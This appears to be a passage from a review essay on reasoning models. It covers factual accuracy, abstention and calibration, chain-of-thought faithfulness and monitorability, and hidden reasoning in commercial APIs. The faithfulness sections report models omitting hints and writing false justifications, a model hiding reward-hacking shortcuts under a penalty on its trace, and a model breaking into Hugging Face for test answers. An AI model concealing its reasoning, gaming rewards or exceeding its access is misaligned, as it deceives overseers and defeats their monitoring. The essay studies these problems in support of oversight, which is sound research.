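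| 14B | 59.1% | 62.8% | 6.8% |
| 32B | 61.2% | 65.1% | 6.3% |

Thinking adds 4 to 7 points, but moving up to the next larger model usually adds more. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model without thinking beats the 4-billion-parameter model with thinking by 6 points. Larger models generally store more facts, so knowledge seems to be the main limit here. In mathematics, a model can work out the answer from the information in the question. Reasoning about an obscure fact may help the model recall it, but adds no new evidence. The traces behind the spoiled answers often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "I'm getting confused", so the second-guessing that helps with mathematics can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

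Rewarding correct facts reduces the damage. Wang and colleagues trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models with GRPO on groups that mixed thinking and non-thinking answers to the same question. If thinking answers to a question are right 40% of the time and direct answers 60%, the thinking answers earn a lower average reward than the group as a whole, and training makes them less likely. In an ordinary group, thinking answers would be compared only with one another. The trained models were more accurate than models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data, and they kept their mathematical ability.

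### Seeing what is there and predicting what comes next

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, built small worlds whose true state a program always knows, so it can check what a model claims about them. One is a gridworld of rooms with doors, fires and floods. Perceptual questions concern what the model's current observation directly shows. Causal questions concern what will happen next, such as which squares a flood will leave passable. Other questions cover chess positions and records of work at a computer's command line. The table gives error rates for two Claude models with thinking off and then on:

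| Questions | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, perceptual | 2.8% → 1.1% | 3.7% → 1.7% |
| Gridworld, causal | 19.7% → 24.0% | 20.1% → 25.2% |
| Gridworld, all | 7.2% → 7.7% | 5.9% → 6.4% |
| Chess, perceptual | 33.3% → 10.7% | 28.0% → 22.7% |
| Chess, causal | 49.0% → 44.0% | 50.0% → 48.0% |
| Chess, all | 39.7% → 19.8% | 33.3% → 24.7% |

In the gridworld, thinking cut perceptual errors by more than half but raised causal errors by 4 to 5 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that simulating the future gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states. Misleading text may also contribute, because some causal levels contain notice boards that contradict what the model has observed. Even accurate boards can increase errors. On one level, Opus 4.6 made errors on 42.0% of questions with an accurate board and 28.4% without it.

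Thinking doesn't always harm causal prediction. It slightly reduced causal errors in chess, and on the command-line tasks Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 79.2% with no thinking to 86.2% at the highest setting, improving on every kind of question. These gains are probably inflated, because a model with thinking off had only 256 tokens for its answer, which left little room to work anything out. The same limit applied in the gridworld, but it can't explain why thinking did harm there.

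### Impossible statistics in a trusted source

A model may be able to spot a fault and still not look for it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company retains. In some threads, one analyst described a sound method but reported impossible statistics. For instance, the analyst put retention at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%, from a sample of 2,400. An interval for a sample of that size should extend about

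1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 2,400) ≈ 0.02

or 2 percentage points, on each side, not 0.03.

The researchers measured how far the model's estimate ŷ moved from the average of the other sources, c, towards the analyst's figure, a:

(ŷ − c) / (a − c)

A score of 0 means the model followed the others, and a score of 1 means it followed the analyst. In one trial the others averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's interval suspicious in its trace, then settled on 52–55%. The midpoint of that range gives a score of 0.86.

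When the researchers showed the retention claim on its own and asked for a statistical review, all six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the thread, the five models with visible traces questioned it in only 12–29% of trials, and often relied on the analyst anyway. Four of the models, three from the Claude 4.5 family and Qwen3-32B, can run with thinking on or off. Thinking did not make any of them better at discounting the impossible numbers. Pradhan and Goley report that scores for impossible and valid statistics differed by no more than 0.03 in either mode, although another of their tables lists Sonnet scores of 0.64 and 0.72, a difference of 0.08. For three of the four models, thinking increased the influence of a detailed method.

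Pradhan and Goley also followed OLMo 3 through its training. RLVR made the model better at rejecting methods that didn't suit the task, and the gap in scores grew from 0.39 to 0.61. The gap between valid and impossible numbers grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. They argue that this training teaches a model to reason from the quantities in a problem but never to check them, which seems right for mathematics problems whose premises are always true.

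Their results are a little more encouraging than their conclusion that prompting produces only blanket scepticism. A checklist naming the exact faults to look for cut Opus 4.5's reliance on the analyst by 0.39 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.18 when they were valid. Opus could evidently tell the two apart to some extent once it was told what to check, but a user who already knew which faults to look for would hardly need the model's help.

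### Medical questions and predicted opinions

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks. Reasoning versions usually beat the instruct versions of the same models. In the Ministral family, from the French company Mistral, they did worse on almost every set, sometimes by a wide margin. Warner and colleagues leave several explanations open:

- the reasoning versions forgot medical knowledge or overfitted during their extra training;
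- the two versions had very different training data after pretraining;
- the reasoning versions had too little training;
- something was wrong with the verifiable rewards;
- some other cause.

Since the instruct versions do better, the family's pretraining can't be the whole problem.

The comparison covers tasks with checkable answers, many of them multiple-choice, so it shows transfer to a new subject more than to a new kind of work. Warner and colleagues also tested open-ended tasks, such as answering patients' questions, and had language models grade the answers. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first on the checkable tasks but eighth of twelve on the open-ended ones. GPT-5 mini was one of the main judges, which may have favoured OpenAI's models. Baichuan M3, a medical model built on a Qwen3 reasoning model, scored about the same as that model on checkable tasks but had a higher average win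 rate on open-ended ones (57% against 52%). Training aimed at a subject can evidently improve open-ended answers without raising scores on checkable questions.

Having the same model reason more mostly helped. Raising the reasoning effort setting of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models improved nearly every medical score. One of the two exceptions was a test of whether a model identifies questions where none of the offered answers is right.

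Results are more mixed for judgements about people. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) had three open-weight models use the earlier answers of 500 members of a German survey panel to predict how they would answer new questions. Thinking left accuracy about the same but made the models better at ranking respondents.

### Questions with no answer

If a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and the owner asks a model how much to give without stating the dog's weight, the model should ask for the weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, including questions with false premises and mathematics problems with key facts removed.

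One study compared two reasoning models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and s1.1, a tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B, with the instruct models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average, and abstention fell even on mathematics and science. The reasoning trace often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. Giving s1.1 more tokens to think raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention rate stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Varying the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

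Both reasoning models learned by imitating traces, so this comparison doesn't test reinforcement learning. But Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series of open models that its developers released after each stage of training. The RLVR stage lowered abstention. The researchers suspect the reward, and simple arithmetic supports them. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" always scores 0, while a guess that is right with probability p scores p on average. A model can therefore never lose by guessing. If a wrong answer cost λ points instead, guessing would pay only when

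p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should abstain whenever it is less than 50% likely to be right. However, the reward can't be the only cause, because Tülu's abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply during imitation training, well before RLVR.

Newer tests show that the effect varies between models. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses pairs of simulated videos. One video shows the outcome of an event, and the other hides it or stops too soon. Thinking made Gemini 2.5 Flash abstain on 4 to 13 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions. But on one set of questions with false premises, Qwen's thinking model for images and video abstained less often than the instruct version (71.7% against 82.3%). In about a quarter of the confident but unfounded answers that the researchers examined, the thinking model's reasoning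 trace contained doubts.

Some questions in HalluWorld's command-line tasks have no answer in the record, so a model should abstain. GPT-5.5 did best at abstaining at high reasoning effort, but at low, medium and extra-high effort it did worse than with no reasoning. In the benchmark's main comparison, run at medium effort, the best systems, GPT-5.5 and o3, still gave a definite answer to nearly a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

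The models often have the information they need to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. Pramono and colleagues could likewise predict from the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model, whether a video contained enough evidence. Telling models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient typically almost doubled their abstention, and most of them lost little accuracy. A system prompt that described when to abstain also helped both reasoning and standard models on AbstentionBench.

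### Stated confidence

Reasoning models do better when someone asks how likely their answer is to be right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers sort N answers into groups by stated confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b. A model that always gives 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an error of 0.2.

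*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with their standard counterparts on six sets of questions. It reports that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 cases. The results for Qwen3 with thinking on are identical to those for another model, QwQ, probably because of a copying error. Without the Qwen3 results, the count is 27 of 30. On TriviaQA, the reasoning version of GLM-4 had a calibration error of 0.029, compared with 0.084 for the standard version, at nearly the same accuracy. On another set of factual questions, the reasoning version was less accurate (57% compared with 64%) but still better calibrated.

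The improvement seems to come from the reasoning the models write out. Their confidence became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and removing the backtracking and the search for alternatives made it less accurate. Standard models also improved when examples in the prompt showed them how to reason this way.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports a result that seems to conflict with this but measures something different. On statements about climate science, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 6% overconfident with no thinking to 21.3% with 384 tokens of thinking. The test compared the model's rating with the confidence that human experts assigned to each statement, whereas Yoon and colleagues compared the model's confidence with its own accuracy. A model could improve at judging its own answers and still misjudge how certain climate scientists are.

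A model can also be better calibrated without having reliable self-knowledge. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes an experiment in which models stated their confidence and then chose whether to answer or abstain. In both reasoning and standard models, stated confidence was more closely related to that choice than to whether the answer was right. *CALIBER* (2026) proposes training two kinds of confidence separately. Before thinking, the model estimates how often it would solve the question. Afterwards, it estimates whether its particular answer is correct.

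### Missing rewards or missing knowledge

One explanation for the uneven results is that training never rewarded the behaviour being tested, in which case a new reward or a plain instruction should help. Another is that some tasks depend on facts the model lacks, which extra reasoning steps can't supply. Improving on those tasks requires more pretraining, a larger model or a way to look things up.

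The knowledge explanation fits the TriviaQA results best, though even there a better reward improved the model's use of knowledge it already had. It fits the results on abstention and the impossible statistics poorly, because models in those tests could often identify the problem when prompted. They lacked the habit of acting on it, which ordinary RLVR doesn't reward and may discourage.

The improvement in calibration complicates the explanation based on missing rewards, because the usual training reward for these models ignores stated confidence. Checking alternatives apparently also gives a model useful evidence about its own answer. The model must still act on that evidence by saying "I don't know", which a reward for right answers alone discourages. Neither explanation accounts well for the gridworld results, where the model had the facts and the questions required step-by-step prediction,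 which thinking should help with.

For open-ended work, the evidence doesn't separate the effect of added facts from the effect of suitable rewards. A good reply to a patient takes both medical knowledge and a sense of what matters to that person, and no simple program can score the second. Baichuan M3 did better than the model it was built from on the open-ended medical tasks, but its extra training may have added facts, used suitable rewards, or both.

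## Experiments on whether the written reasoning explains the answer

When a question had no answer, reasoning models often wrote doubts in the trace and then answered confidently, so the trace showed uncertainty that the answer did not. A trace can also omit something in the prompt that determined the model's answer, and anyone who reads that trace as an explanation will be misled.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace describes what determined the answer. Faithful reasoning need not be sound. A trace with an arithmetic error is faithful if the error produced the wrong answer. Reasoning can also be sound but unfaithful, as when a student copies an answer and then writes a correct proof of it.

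### What the reward requires

Ordinary RLVR rewards only the final answer, so two traces that end in the same answer receive the same reward, even if one misrepresents how the model reached it. Training still favours useful traces, because they lead to right answers more often. In a long calculation, a useful trace is also mostly faithful, since the model uses the partial results it has written. But a model may work out the answer to an easy question before it writes anything, and then the reward hardly constrains what the trace contains.

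In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that one advantage of rewarding only outcomes in training, and leaving the reasoning trace alone, is that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki adds that this doesn't mean a model will write out tendencies it can act on without written reasoning.

### The hint experiment

In April 2025 Anthropic tested the faithfulness of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options. In some cases the hint was a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated the answer, and in others it sat in made-up metadata attached to the question. A more troubling kind told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system and then gave the answer. Some hints were right and others deliberately wrong. If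 the hint changed the model's answer, the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned it. In simplified form, the score is

faithfulness = (changed answers whose trace mentions the hint) / (all answers changed to match the hint)

If a hint changes 80 answers and 20 of those 80 reasoning traces mention it, faithfulness is 25%. A full calculation also has to allow for answers that would have changed without the hint.

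Averaged over all hint types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. Unfaithful traces were on average much longer than faithful ones, so the models were not leaving the hint out to save space.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (January 2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than standard models did. It suggests that rule-based rewards may encourage faithfulness.

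In their next experiment, which bears on that suggestion, Anthropic's researchers rewarded an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for correct answers to hard mathematics and programming problems. They expected the model to rely more on its trace and so to mention hints more often. Faithfulness, the share of hint-influenced answers whose traces mention the hint, at first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 41% on the science questions of GPQA. It then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, despite much more training. Rewards for right answers therefore seem to help only a little.

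The researchers also rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. It learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but in more than half of the training environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead. The reward did not penalize mentioning the hint. The model apparently left it out because it could earn the reward without mentioning it.

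### How much the rate depends on the test

R1 appeared far more faithful a year later in *Lie to Me* (2026), which reports that the model acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, almost twice the rate Anthropic found. The paper gives three likely reasons for the difference: its hints were more explicit, the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and the language model that judged the traces accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgments.

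A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so it makes little sense to compare rates from different studies. Hints that point to the right answer are also hard to interpret, because a model that answers correctly after seeing one may have worked the question out properly on the second try, and a trace that omits the hint would then be accurate. Hints that point to a wrong answer make a clearer test. Still, even by the more generous measurement, about one in four answers influenced by a hint come with no acknowledgment of it.

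Few outsiders can run this test properly on the strongest models of late 2026, because their developers withhold the raw traces. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests some models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor, often another language model, can catch a system misbehaving by reading its actions and reasoning. A trace can be useful for this without being a complete explanation, as long as it reveals what the monitor is looking for.

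### When the reward reads the trace

In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from the model's safety card. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During the run, open discussion of shortcuts in the written reasoning fell by 61%, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

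The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared, so the number of shortcuts the model acknowledged probably fell by much less. Suppose the 26% is growth in the number of shortcuts, so that the model took 100 at the start and 126 at the end. It would have mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, a fall of only 10%, while the number it did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. On this rough estimate, most of the change came from new shortcuts that the model never mentioned.

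Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the model's thoughts. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty on the thoughts caused the fall in the other run.

Accidents of this kind don't always do obvious damage. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded traces while training some of its models, and concluded that this was unlikely to have affected their monitorability much. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an external review by Redwood Research, agrees, and its author estimates that OpenAI's investigation removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying the affected models. Google's penalty directly targeted the behaviour that the traces would otherwise have disclosed, which may explain its clear effect.

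A reward can also push the other way. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. For a question x, a trace z and an output y, the measure is mutual information,

I(z; y | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | x, z)

where H is uncertainty in bits. If the question alone leaves two outputs equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A trace that settles which one will follow is worth 1 bit, and a trace that fits both equally well is worth nothing. The method needs no labels and no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor. It improved monitorability in all three test models whose traces had become less informative. In other models, it made unsafe responses easier to predict from the trace.

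This training rewards consistency between the trace and the output, which is only part of faithfulness. In the hint experiment, a model could write a trace that supports the hinted option with invented reasons. A reader would be able to predict the answer perfectly from that trace without learning that it came from the hint.

### What a model can do without a trace

Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps a model can carry out in a row before it has to write something down. A model that can carry out more steps within its layers needs to write less, so a reader can learn less from what it writes.

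OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) studied two abilities relevant to whether a trace explains the answer: what a model can do without a trace, and controllability, which is how well a model can shape its own trace. Ability without a trace improved as the base model's perplexity fell, meaning that it predicted text better, and with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as developers scale them up.

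OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, and they fall well short of showing that a model conceals anything. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its working when it has room to, and it may reshape its trace only when asked. The results on ability without a trace still matter for comparing reasoning and standard models, because they tie that ability to pretraining and architecture. A developer could therefore get less informative traces by using a better base model, even with the same reasoning training.

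*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) collects results in which base-model perplexity was strongly correlated with what the finished models could do without writing out their reasoning. This is unsurprising, since a model that is better in general should also be better at working silently, but it suggests that developers can't easily improve general ability without also improving silent reasoning.

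### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, writes out its reasoning less often than the company's earlier models. Shortly before the release, The Information reported that a new technique in Astra might make the model's reasoning less visible. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth", also called a looped transformer, in part of the model, and that safety experts were alarmed.

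A looped transformer sends each token through some of its layers several times, while an ordinary one sends it through every layer once. If a model has 60 layers and runs 20 of them three times, each token gets 100 layers of computation from 60 layers of weights. The extra passes produce activations, which nobody can read as text.

Critics fear that models will do more and more of their thinking in hidden layers. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety nonprofit Nightingale, told Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, that the loss of insight into models' reasoning was "an even bigger deal" than a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke into the AI library Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra has only three or four loops, and reports several critics' concern that OpenAI has started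 a race towards models with more. That would be much less worrying if adding loops to this design brought little benefit.

OpenAI disputes The Information's report. According to Mills, the company says that Astra is not thinking in a hidden layer and that it did not intend the reduction in written reasoning. *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese edition of an essay by the technical author Sebastian Raschka, recounts Pachocki's public reply that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra can't be doing vastly more sequential work per token than GPT-4 did in 2023.

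Raschka argues that looping doesn't by itself suppress a reasoning trace. More passes may reduce the number of written steps a model needs, but so does making the model larger. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than the larger Sol, from the same family, to reach similar performance, yet people don't criticize Sol for being less transparent. On this view, Astra writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less.

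Raschka's explanation is plausible, and there is no public evidence that the loops caused the change. But it concerns why the traces got shorter, and the critics care mainly about what is missing from them. The missing text may be false starts, which a reader can easily do without, or steps that the model now performs silently, which are a more serious loss. Length alone doesn't show which has happened. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that the model's traces have become harder to monitor, and Pachocki writes that the company can rely on them less and less. He attributes this to models' greater ability without a trace, their growing skill at manipulating their own reasoning, and the way that reasoning now blends with messages and tool use, which developers have to supervise.

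As Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Pachocki also helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report this kind of change. The paper calls traces a promising but possibly fragile means of oversight that will miss some misbehaviour.

### Tasks that need the trace

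Models in the hint experiment could easily leave the hint out of their traces, because following a hint takes very little computation and doesn't require writing anything down. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were not hard enough to require a trace, and that on harder tasks a model may be unable to avoid mentioning its real reasoning.

Faithfulness depends on the difficulty of the process that produced the answer, not the difficulty of the question. Anthropic's finding that faithfulness was lower on harder questions doesn't contradict this, because a harder question doesn't make a hint harder to follow and, if anything, gives the model more reason to rely on it. In the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, models that failed when they had to answer directly succeeded once they wrote out their steps. When a model needs the written steps to reach its answer, a reader can often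 use them to find where a wrong total came from.

The same should hold for misbehaviour that takes planning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the traces of reasoning models can be far more effective than monitoring their actions and outputs alone. However, even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, the trace only has to contain the steps the model can't do without writing them down. It may set out a long plan but omit the simple consideration that led the model to choose that plan.

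This protection also shrinks as models improve, because a task that needs a trace in one generation may not need one in the next. The useful measurement is therefore the gap between a model's abilities with and without a trace. The LessWrong author draganover wants every leading developer to publish how its models' ability without a trace changes with base-model perplexity, as OpenAI has done. Outsiders can't measure the gap for GPT-6 Astra because they can't switch its reasoning off.

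## Commercial services: what hidden reasoning keeps from outside analysts

A customer who sends a question to a commercial reasoning model usually gets back an answer, a count of the reasoning tokens and, on request, a summary of the reasoning. The provider keeps the trace itself. Hidden reasoning tokens are the parts of a trace that a provider generates and bills for but does not show. Most of the studies of open-weight models need more information than customers receive, so researchers can't repeat them on the leading commercial models.

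### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning tokens. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide that predates GPT-6, each response includes a count of these tokens, and the company charges for them as output tokens. Customers can request a summary of the reasoning, though for the latest models they may first have to verify their organisation with OpenAI. If a customer sets the output limit too low, the model may reach that limit before it starts its answer, and the customer will pay for the reasoning but receive no answer.

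Google has much the same policy for its Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models. It provides summaries on request and charges for the full thoughts. However, the count of thinking tokens is sometimes missing. In *Batch Prediction*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that batch jobs on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned no count, although the responses included an encrypted signature showing that the model had been thinking. The same program got the count from two older Gemini models. The omission looks more like a fault than a policy, but it left the user unable to track the cost of thinking.

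Anthropic offers no setting that returns the raw trace. On its newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, customers get a summary only if they ask for one. A different model writes the summary. The service may refuse requests that try to get Claude to repeat its internal reasoning in the answer. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, customers pay for the full thinking whichever display setting they choose, and the summary is free. In the guide's sample usage report, thinking accounts for 312 of 348 output tokens.

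All three companies can also return the reasoning in encrypted form. The customer can't read it, but their software sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls Anthropic's encrypted copy a significant advance. The copy might help settle a billing dispute, since the customer has it from the time of the answer, but only if the company agreed to decrypt it.

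Someone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3 can see every token of the trace, record the activations that produced it and rerun the model with different settings. But developers often keep their training data private and don't always release the base model.

### The reasons for hiding traces

When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it said it had decided to hide the model's raw reasoning from users after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring that reasoning. The company argued that monitoring works only if the model can express its thoughts freely, so it did not want to train the reasoning to comply with its policies. It also did not want to show users the unfiltered text that would result.

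The monitoring argument for hiding traces has some force. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning shows what can happen when training rewards a trace for looking good. But a company could show the trace without training on it. Customer complaints might then create pressure to clean it up, which is a fair worry, but hiding the trace means that few people outside the company can monitor it. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, objects more broadly that AI should not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

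The strongest commercial reason to hide reasoning traces is to prevent distillation. A competitor could gain a lot by training its own model on them. DeepSeek found that imitating R1 improved a Qwen model far more than applying reinforcement learning directly to that model did. Sun and colleagues add that raw traces could reveal how a company's tools and agents work together and could help people get around its safeguards. Anthropic also says that summaries prevent misuse. But distillation requires a large number of traces, while researchers often need only a few hundred, so the risk of distillation doesn't explain why a company couldn't share a small sample with vetted researchers under a confidentiality agreement.

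Readability is a much weaker reason for hiding the reasoning. Traces are long and full of false starts, but a provider could show the summary by default and the full text to anyone who wanted it. Sun and colleagues also mention that hiding the internal steps lets a company change its models, prompts and tools without changing what customers see. That is convenient for engineers, but it means researchers can't be sure that the system they tested last month is the one they are testing now.

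### What each kind of study needs

| Study | What it needs | Open-weight model | Closed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing a model before and after training | Base model and later versions | Often | No |
| Counting changed weights, merging models | Weights | Yes | No |
| Probes, steering vectors, grafted layers | Activations and a way to change them | Yes | No |
| Looking for lucky answers, errors or unmentioned hints | Full traces | Yes | A summary at most |
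| Editing a trace and letting the model continue | Full traces and control of the input | Yes | No |
| Measuring how probable a trace was | Probability of each token | Yes | No |
| Pass@k | Many attempts at each problem | Yes | Yes, for a fee |
| Changing how varied the attempts are | Temperature and top-p settings | Yes | Depends on the provider and model |
| Comparing answers with and without a trace | A thinking mode that switches off | On hybrid models | On some models, but not the strongest |
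| Comparing accuracy at equal length | Token counts | Yes | The provider's own count |

Closed services allow repeated sampling, but without the base model an analyst can draw only one of the two pass@k curves. Even that curve may be hard to interpret. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature to check whether its coverage was lower only because its answers varied less. Nobody outside Anthropic can run this check on the company's current models, which reject any temperature or top-p other than the default. Google allows other temperatures in at least one case, since the forum user's requests to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite set it to 0.05.

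### What an answer alone can't tell an analyst

Wen and colleagues could separate sound solutions to AIME problems from lucky ones because they had traces to judge. An analyst who receives only a correct whole number from a closed model can't tell whether the model derived it, remembered it or guessed it. A summary helps a little, but the model that writes it might leave out a wrong step or make a guess look like a derivation. The raw trace may also be unfaithful, so a summary adds a second possible distortion. The problem is much smaller when the answer contains the whole argument. A computer can check a Lean proof, and unit tests can check a program, without anyone knowing how the model arrived at either.

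Errors are also hard to locate without the reasoning trace. Suppose a model gets the wrong total when adding up 100 numbers that it looks up in a list, as in the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues. It may have looked up the wrong number, added incorrectly or skipped an item, and these mistakes need different fixes. The trace would usually show which mistake it made. The analyst can ask the model to write out its steps in the answer, but that changes the task, and the model may write those steps after it has found its total.

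Another difficulty is that customers test a whole service, not just the model. Sun and colleagues point out that a service may make several function calls while it reasons and show only the final output. These hidden calls could completely change the conclusion of a test. On the longer hidden-rule problems of Koplow and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always failed without tools and nearly always succeeded when it could run code. Anyone who didn't know that a service was running code would wrongly conclude that the model itself could do long calculations accurately.

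Hidden extra attempts would have a similar effect. If a model solves a problem in 40% of independent attempts, and the service makes eight attempts and always recognises a correct one, the customer sees a success rate of

1 − 0.6⁸ ≈ 98%

and would naturally report it as pass@1. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen, because the service may well be better for it. But the result says little about what reasoning training did to the model.

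### Checking the bill

Researchers have made more technical progress on a narrower problem, which is whether customers can check that they received the tokens they paid for. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, print the usage report from one call to OpenAI's o4-mini:

| Part of the call | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 130 |
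| Hidden reasoning | 2,624 |
| Visible answer | 326 |
| Billed as output | 2,950 |
| Total | 3,080 |

By these figures, the customer could see only 11% of the output. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for OpenAI's o3. At that price, the reasoning would cost about 10.5 cents and the answer 1.3 cents. If the provider overstated the reasoning by 30%, the charge for output would rise by 27%, and the only other change the customer could see would be in the reported token count.

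Sun and colleagues found that o4-mini and o3 produce on average about 25 reasoning tokens per answer token, o1 produces 39 and o3-mini produces 46, so this call is not an extreme case. At 25 to 1, customers can't see 96% of the output tokens they pay for.

One of the larger examples from Wang and colleagues is less reliable. They cite a test run of o3 that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772, and warn that a 30% overcount of its hidden tokens could cost more than $12,000. But $66,772 works out at about $600 per million tokens, 15 times o3's listed price. At o1's listed price of $60, the run would have cost about $6,660, so the $66,772 figure probably has a misplaced decimal point. The researchers describe overcharging as a risk created by providers' incentives and don't accuse any company of it.

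### CoIn: a hash tree and a test of relevance

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit in which the provider keeps the trace secret but commits to its contents. The method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text, and a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any data into a short code. It is practically impossible to find different data that produces the same code.

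1. The provider divides the trace into blocks, for example of 256 tokens. It computes an embedding for each token and each block, using a model that the auditor has chosen. A token's fingerprint is its own embedding joined to that of its block.
2. The provider hashes every fingerprint. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash is left. This structure is a hash tree, and the last hash is its root. The provider gives the root to the auditor.
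3. If a customer doubts the bill, the auditor asks for the fingerprints of a random sample of tokens, by default 10% of the tokens in 30% of the blocks. With each one the provider supplies the neighbouring hashes on the way up the tree, and the auditor recomputes the root. If it doesn't match, the provider has changed something.
4. Two small neural networks then judge relevance. One compares the sampled tokens with their block, and the other compares the block with the final answer. Each produces a score between 0 and 1.
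5. If the scores are high enough, the audit ends. If not, the auditor checks another block, and goes on until the trace passes or no blocks are left. In that case the auditor flags the provider, and the customer may ask to see the original reasoning.

The o4-mini trace of 2,624 tokens would make 11 blocks. Its tree would have 4,096 leaves, the next power of two above 2,624, so 12 neighbouring hashes would connect any token to the root.

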